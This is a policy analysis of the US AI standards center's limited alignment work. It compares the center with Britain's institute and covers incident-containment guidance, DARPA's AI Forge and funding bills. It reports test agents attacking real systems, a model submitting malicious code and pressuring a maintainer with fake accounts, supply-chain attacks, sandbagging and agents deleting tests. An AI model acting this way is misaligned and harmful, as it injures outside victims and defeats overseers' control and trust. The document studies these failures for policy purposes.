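According to Johnson, the agencies warn against the common practice of relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this because their tests produced too much data for people to read. The center had used both AI reviewers and people in its own search for cheating.

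The agencies list several subjects under "Areas for Future Work", including a way to score the severity of incidents. Severity matters because only significant actions count and some practices may apply only to more serious incidents. Without a common scale, two companies could record the same event differently, and nobody could reliably compare their totals. Another subject is how to use AI systems to test the defenses of critical systems. For now, the agencies advise using AI for these tests only where an agent that strayed from its task could not harm a critical system.

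### Causes and training

The agencies say the guidance should help companies deal with "incidents in which SI systems do not act as intended or authorized". That is close to a definition of misalignment, and none of the center's earlier guidance had focused so closely on the problem. Its 2024 guidance on misuse excluded accidental harms.

The agencies' approach, though, is to contain agents rather than change them. None of the ten headings mentions the causes of an agent's behavior or ways to train it differently. "Training" is in the title because incidents can happen while a developer is training a model. In their introduction, the agencies attribute what is new about these incidents mainly to the agents' autonomy and advanced hacking skills. These help explain how an agent could break into a real company, but not why it would do so when its task was to attack a simulated one.

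Alignment researchers would look for that explanation in the model and its training. Perhaps the developer rewarded the agent for completing hacking tasks and never penalized it for going outside them. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and give both a task that put a harmless imitation of an outside system within reach. If the copy trained with the penalty left the imitation alone much more often, the missing penalty would be a likely cause and adding it would be a possible remedy.

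The fifth practice, on evidence, gives companies a chance to do such work, since investigators analyzing an incident's records can ask why the agent acted as it did. The seventh is less promising because its heading calls for stronger containment before an agent resumes its activity but mentions no check on the model itself. A company could repair its test environment and restart a model that was as likely to attack outsiders as before.

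Containment is a sensible first step because a company has to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital long before it understands the cause. Restricting network access works whether the agent is misaligned or confused. Cybersecurity specialists told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that familiar security and policy measures could largely control the risks. The summer's incidents partly support this view, because experts said the test environments had lacked some of the controls and outside monitoring that the agencies now recommend.

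Containment is less effective once an agent is doing real work. A tester can cut a model off from the internet, but the payment agent needs access to payment software to do its job, and it can use that access to do harm. When an operator can't restrict an agent as tightly, safety depends more on how the agent tends to behave.

OpenAI had already put more emphasis on causes. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually become full safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Its early guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operations, and "investigations of misalignment incidents".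 The first two overlap with the government's practices. The third at least names misalignment as something to investigate, although a company that investigates its own models has reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

The government's guidance could still help alignment researchers indirectly, by giving the center examples of misbehavior that nobody had staged. Companies would have to keep good evidence and report their incidents to the center, which would then have to study the causes.

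### Voluntary practices and outside victims

The ten practices are voluntary, though NSA "strongly" encourages organizations to adopt them. Johnson calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments for AI models, but it only recommends notifying the government, so companies can still decide whether to report an embarrassing incident.

The agencies partly address this by recommending that companies work with independent auditors. Some critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use more established cybersecurity firms. A company may need both kinds of auditor, because cybersecurity firms would be a sensible choice for checking whether a test environment is secure but a less obvious one for finding out why a model attacked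 something, which requires experience with how models behave.

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) criticized the guidance from the point of view of the people whose systems agents break into. According to the piece's summary line, the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The eighth practice covers coordinating with affected parties, and the second includes setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents and supply information. However, the practices are for organizations that run agents. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network can follow NIST's ordinary advice on cybersecurity incidents, but it may not know that the intruder is an AI agent that escaped from a test, or which company to call. The hospital depends on the developer to notice the escape and get in touch, and the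 guidance does not require the developer to do either.

On May 1, CISA, the NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, as CISA (2026) announced. This earlier guide does not fill the gap because it is for organizations that want to use agents, and the hospital may not use any.

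### The workshop on incidents

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked NIST to help prepare for AI incidents. In response, NIST held a workshop on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and published the findings on November 2 as Internal Report 8621, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

The report is broader than the October guidance. It covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Participants discussed how organizations now manage such incidents, which guidelines exist, where preparations fall short, and who should be responsible for what.

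That last question is hard to answer when an agent is involved, because several organizations may share control of it. Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds it into a payment agent, and a shop using the agent discovers unauthorized refunds. The second company may hold the records of what the agent did, but only the first can retrain the model. Unless the three have agreed in advance who keeps the evidence and who contacts whom, the first company may never learn that its model misbehaved.

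NIST plans to clarify these responsibilities and to work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. It also intends to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources to help model developers prepare, in addition to the one supplied by the October guidance.

Attacks on AI systems fall under security against outside attackers, and misuse falls under safeguard testing. Unintended actions are the subject in the report closest to alignment. But incident management means limiting the damage and learning what happened, and NIST's list of future work includes no research into why models take unintended actions. The report and the October guidance are both best classed as security work, although the guidance deals with a problem that alignment researchers also study.

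### The draft on measuring uplift

CAISI returned to capabilities on November 24, when it published NIST's draft SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public has until February 22 to comment.

Uplift is the amount by which AI improves people's performance at a task. In a simple study, researchers divide volunteers into two groups at random, give only one group an AI system, and compare the results:

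uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

If 60% of programmers with an AI assistant repaired a payment program, compared with 45% of those without one, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who do not.

A study of this kind can show how much a model changes what a beginner can do in a laboratory, which the center's 2024 biology tests could not. Those tests measured how well a model answered questions about laboratory research, but a model can do well on such questions and still be of little help to a beginner at the bench. The change in what the beginner can do is more informative than the model's score for judging the danger that AI might help someone build a weapon.

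Uplift studies are capability evaluations, since they measure how useful a model is to people who ask for its help. Uplift may be low because the model lacks the knowledge, because it refuses to answer, or because people don't know how to use it well. The model could also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which would be a matter for alignment research, but comparing the average results of people with and without the model would not be enough to detect it.

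## Why alignment research stayed small

The center has published no test designed to measure deception or hidden aims in a model, and no study of what causes them. Four explanations are plausible: the change of government in 2025, a lack of money and staff, NIST's habit of measuring technology instead of developing it, and a mandate that centered on misuse from the start. Britain's institute is a useful comparison because it began at about the same time, tested some of the same models, and also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, replacing it with "security".

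### The change of government

The center had published no alignment research before January 2025, so the Trump administration did not cause the lack of it. The center came closest to alignment under Trump, with its search for cheating in December 2025 and its guidance on control incidents in October 2026.

The administration made a future alignment program less likely. In 2026 officials dropped an alignment researcher as director within days and told the center to pause its public reports on models. The center might have started alignment research that year without those decisions, but they came too late to be the reason it did none in 2024.

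The administration was also not against alignment research itself. It called for research on interpretability and control in its AI Action Plan, and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has since started a program on both.

### Britain's institute after its renaming

UK AISI dropped bias and disinformation from its work when it changed its name in February 2025, but it expanded its research on misaligned AI. It had been planning studies of "loss of control and autonomy" since August 2024. In March 2025, it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. The "Control" category on its blog has four posts from 2025, the first from April, and none from before the renaming.

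In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". He listed alignment tests, ways to detect sandbagging, and ControlArena, a free software library for control experiments, among the year's achievements. The institute now names alignment and control as two of its research areas, separate from cyber misuse and safeguards, and has a dedicated alignment team.

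One of the institute's alignment studies in 2026 began with an accident in its own tests. During a hacking test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says the attack did no harm.

UK AISI investigated the cause in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). To test whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the target for part of the exercise, the staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

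This is evidence against the innocent explanation, though the model may not have believed what the testers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test. The British study examined why an agent had needed containing, whereas the American guidance on incidents, published a week earlier, was mostly about how to contain agents.

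The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for this behavior in simulations. In September it reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. In April the institute had published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Britain also has a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment team. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other funders listed include Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes,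 but not CAISI.

The British program has limits too. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government's February 2026 announcement of the grants, promised a second round. UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

So a government can take "safety" out of an institute's name and still expand its alignment research. But when Britain renamed its institute, it removed subjects that had little to do with alignment, while the Commerce Department gave the renamed American center new duties concerning foreign rivals and foreign regulation.

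### Money and staff

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Congress capped its funding at that amount for fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for all NIST AI research (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*). Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30.

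| | The American center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, 2026 | Up to $10 million | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| Proposed or promised increase | To $27 million, requested for fiscal year 2027 | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Alignment team | None known | Yes |
| Grants for outside alignment research | None known | Over £27 million, with partners |

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the additional £120 million. The yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last. The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so the gap in resources is larger than the difference in budgets.

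UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The best evidence of the American center's size is the administration's 2027 budget request, which includes an increase of about $16 million for the center and 34 new positions for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is roughly $470,000 per position, including computing and other costs. At that rate, the center's existing $10 million would support about 21 people. The true number could be well above this rough estimate if other budgets pay for some of the staff.

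The team's small size limited what it could do, but money was probably not the main obstacle to alignment research. The center could have done at least a few small studies. Its staff searched for cheating in transcripts they already had, and a propensity evaluation can run on the same virtual computers as a capability evaluation. The center's plans for a larger budget also did not include more alignment studies.

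The 2027 request is stronger evidence because it shows what the administration would do with nearly three times the money. About $11 million of the increase would fund evaluations of American and foreign systems for "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats". Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The House Science Committee mentions no money for alignment in its summary. The administration made the request in April 2026, two months before officials told the center to stop publishing its model reviews.

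### The habit of measuring

NIST's expertise is in measurement, so one would expect a center inside NIST to measure misaligned behavior and leave the remedies to others. The center has indeed published no new way of training a model to be honest or to stop cheating.

The US institute has also done little to measure alignment. Evaluators can count how often an agent deceives its user, just as they can count how often it breaks into a server. Several UK AISI studies made measurements of this kind, which did not require training a better model.

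In slides from March 2026, NIST divides the center's testing into general capabilities, national security, Chinese models and the security of agents, with no category for what models tend to do without being told to. Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, aims to change how people measure the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which could easily include honesty. So a culture of measurement doesn't explain why the center has so few alignment tests, though it does explain why the center develops no alignment methods.

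### A mandate centered on misuse

The center's mandate explains more. Under both presidents, the center largely kept to its assigned subjects and turned to alignment only where it affected one of them, as one would expect if the mandate was decisive. The staff studied cheating because it made their test scores unreliable, and asked about misaligned agents in a request for information on security. They wrote about agents acting without instructions after agents had broken into real organizations.

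The center's focus areas, according to NIST's slides, are tracking competition with China, spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, deploying it securely and protecting it from adversaries. The center could justify an alignment project as part of secure deployment, but it could complete everything on the list without one.

One weakness of this explanation is that the mandate did not prohibit alignment research, and the American leaders could have done more of it. The institute's first director had spoken of studying why models produce the outputs they do, and its head of AI safety was an alignment researcher. UK AISI also tested for hacking and biological misuse, but its leaders still included alignment research in its work.

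However, they had far less room for optional work, which about 20 people with a long list of assigned tasks are likely to drop. The mandate and the small budget together best explain the lack of alignment research, and both date from before 2025. The later political change made the gap harder to close.

### AI Forge

Some of the federal government's alignment research is now going to universities through AI Forge, a program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed with CAISI's help. NSF announced it in June 2026.

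DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five on each of the subjects the AI Action Plan had named: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

DARPA defines "AI control" more broadly than most researchers do, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This definition includes alignment, and the first control challenge is about two of the main problems in alignment.

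- *Goal misspecification* occurs when the training objective does not capture what people want, which may be why the coding agent deletes its tests.
- *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when something a model learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. A payment agent that trained only on imaginary accounts might learn to move money freely, then do the same with real customers' money.

DARPA wants researchers to address these problems by changing the model itself, for example with new kinds of fine-tuning. One aim is a model that recognizes when it is unsure and stops to ask a person if the stakes are high. The payment agent would ask before its first real transfer.

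Other challenges in the program are also close to alignment:

- **Causes.** When a monitor notices an agent straying from its task, researchers would look for the reason, and might trace the behavior to a particular part of its training.
- **Containment.** Researchers would build sandboxes on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. Since checking every action would be too slow, a person or program might approve only the risky ones in advance and review a sample of the rest later.
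- **Intervention.** Researchers would develop ways to correct an agent while it is working, such as taking away a tool or changing the model's internal activity.
- **Evaluation.** Testers would look for deception and drifting goals, using tests that change often enough to be useful even with agents that can recognize a test.

The robustness challenges are mainly about outside attackers. They include poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, a subject the center is responsible for but has no known published research on.

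In August 2026, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call to universities. First-round projects were limited to $1.5 million each, so the center's entire annual budget would pay for only six of the largest. Projects last 12 months, so the first ones are unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027.

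A second set of challenges appeared in autumn 2026, with nine topics and a new area called AI assurance, according to AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One of the control topics is how to keep authority over AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own.

CAISI helped guide the choice of AI Forge's original challenges, and the program lists it as a government sponsor. DARPA, NSF and CAISI have not published in detail how they divide the work. The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition, and a governing council chooses the winners. Research teams should normally release their results under open-source licenses, so outsiders may learn more from AI Forge than from CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

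The Department of Energy is not a listed sponsor, and staff of the national laboratories cannot join the research teams. This excludes the ten department laboratories that belong to the center's taskforce on national security testing. NSF's future contribution is uncertain because the administration asked Congress to cut the agency's regular funding from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in fiscal year 2027.

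AI Forge is strong evidence that the administration did not reject alignment research as a subject. DARPA openly describes "misalignment" and "deception" as national security problems. But the program's purpose limits the research. Universities will work on agents for defense and intelligence agencies, and nobody has promised that the universities will test the models the public uses.

### Whether the center should do this research itself

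There is a reasonable case for leaving alignment research to others. AI companies have the models and the computing power, and universities have many more researchers than a small standards office. DARPA is used to funding projects even when most of them may fail. With $10 million a year, the center may do more good by developing reliable tests that everyone can use than by adding one more small research group. It can also borrow expertise. NIST's slides list METR among the organizations the center has agreements with.

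Companies also have a commercial reason to work on alignment, since customers do not want agents that delete their tests. DARPA argues that industry neglects its challenges because they bring no immediate profit. This argument is more convincing for battlefield agents than for reliable coding agents.

However, someone in the government has to be able to judge what the companies say about their models. Suppose a developer reports that its agent attacked a stranger's server only because it thought the server was part of a test. An official without alignment expertise could accept or reject the explanation but could not check it. UK AISI had staff who could replay the scenario, change what the model knew and compare the results, which in that case counted against the innocent explanation.

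Outside evaluators can do similar work, but they usually depend on companies for access to the models and sometimes for permission to publish. A government that relied entirely on them would still need people who could tell a good study from a poor one. The center will need such people if companies begin sending it reports of control incidents, and when AI Forge's researchers present their results.

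The reply is a good reason for the center to employ some alignment specialists, but not for it to compete with the companies at training models. A few people could run propensity evaluations, repeat important experiments and check developers' explanations of incidents. This work would suit NIST's traditional role, and universities could continue to look for remedies.

### Proposals in Congress

The House science committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, to advance Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. The authorized amount is twice the center's current budget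 but less than the $27 million the administration requested.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. He also proposed removing the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger budget and promised to work on the figure. FedScoop (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Obernolte in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

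Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a broader draft on June 4. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would write the center into law and override state AI laws for three years. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a compliance consultancy, reports that it would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2029. The consultancy also notes strong opposition to overriding state laws, so funding the center and overriding state laws in the same bill could make the money harder to obtain.

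The center was still receiving $10 million a year in November. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

At the same meeting in June, the science committee approved a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary program to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. The program would be another security project if NIST took "flaws" to mean only weaknesses that attackers can exploit, but including deception and other uninstructed behavior would give NIST a reason to collect evidence of misalignment year after year.
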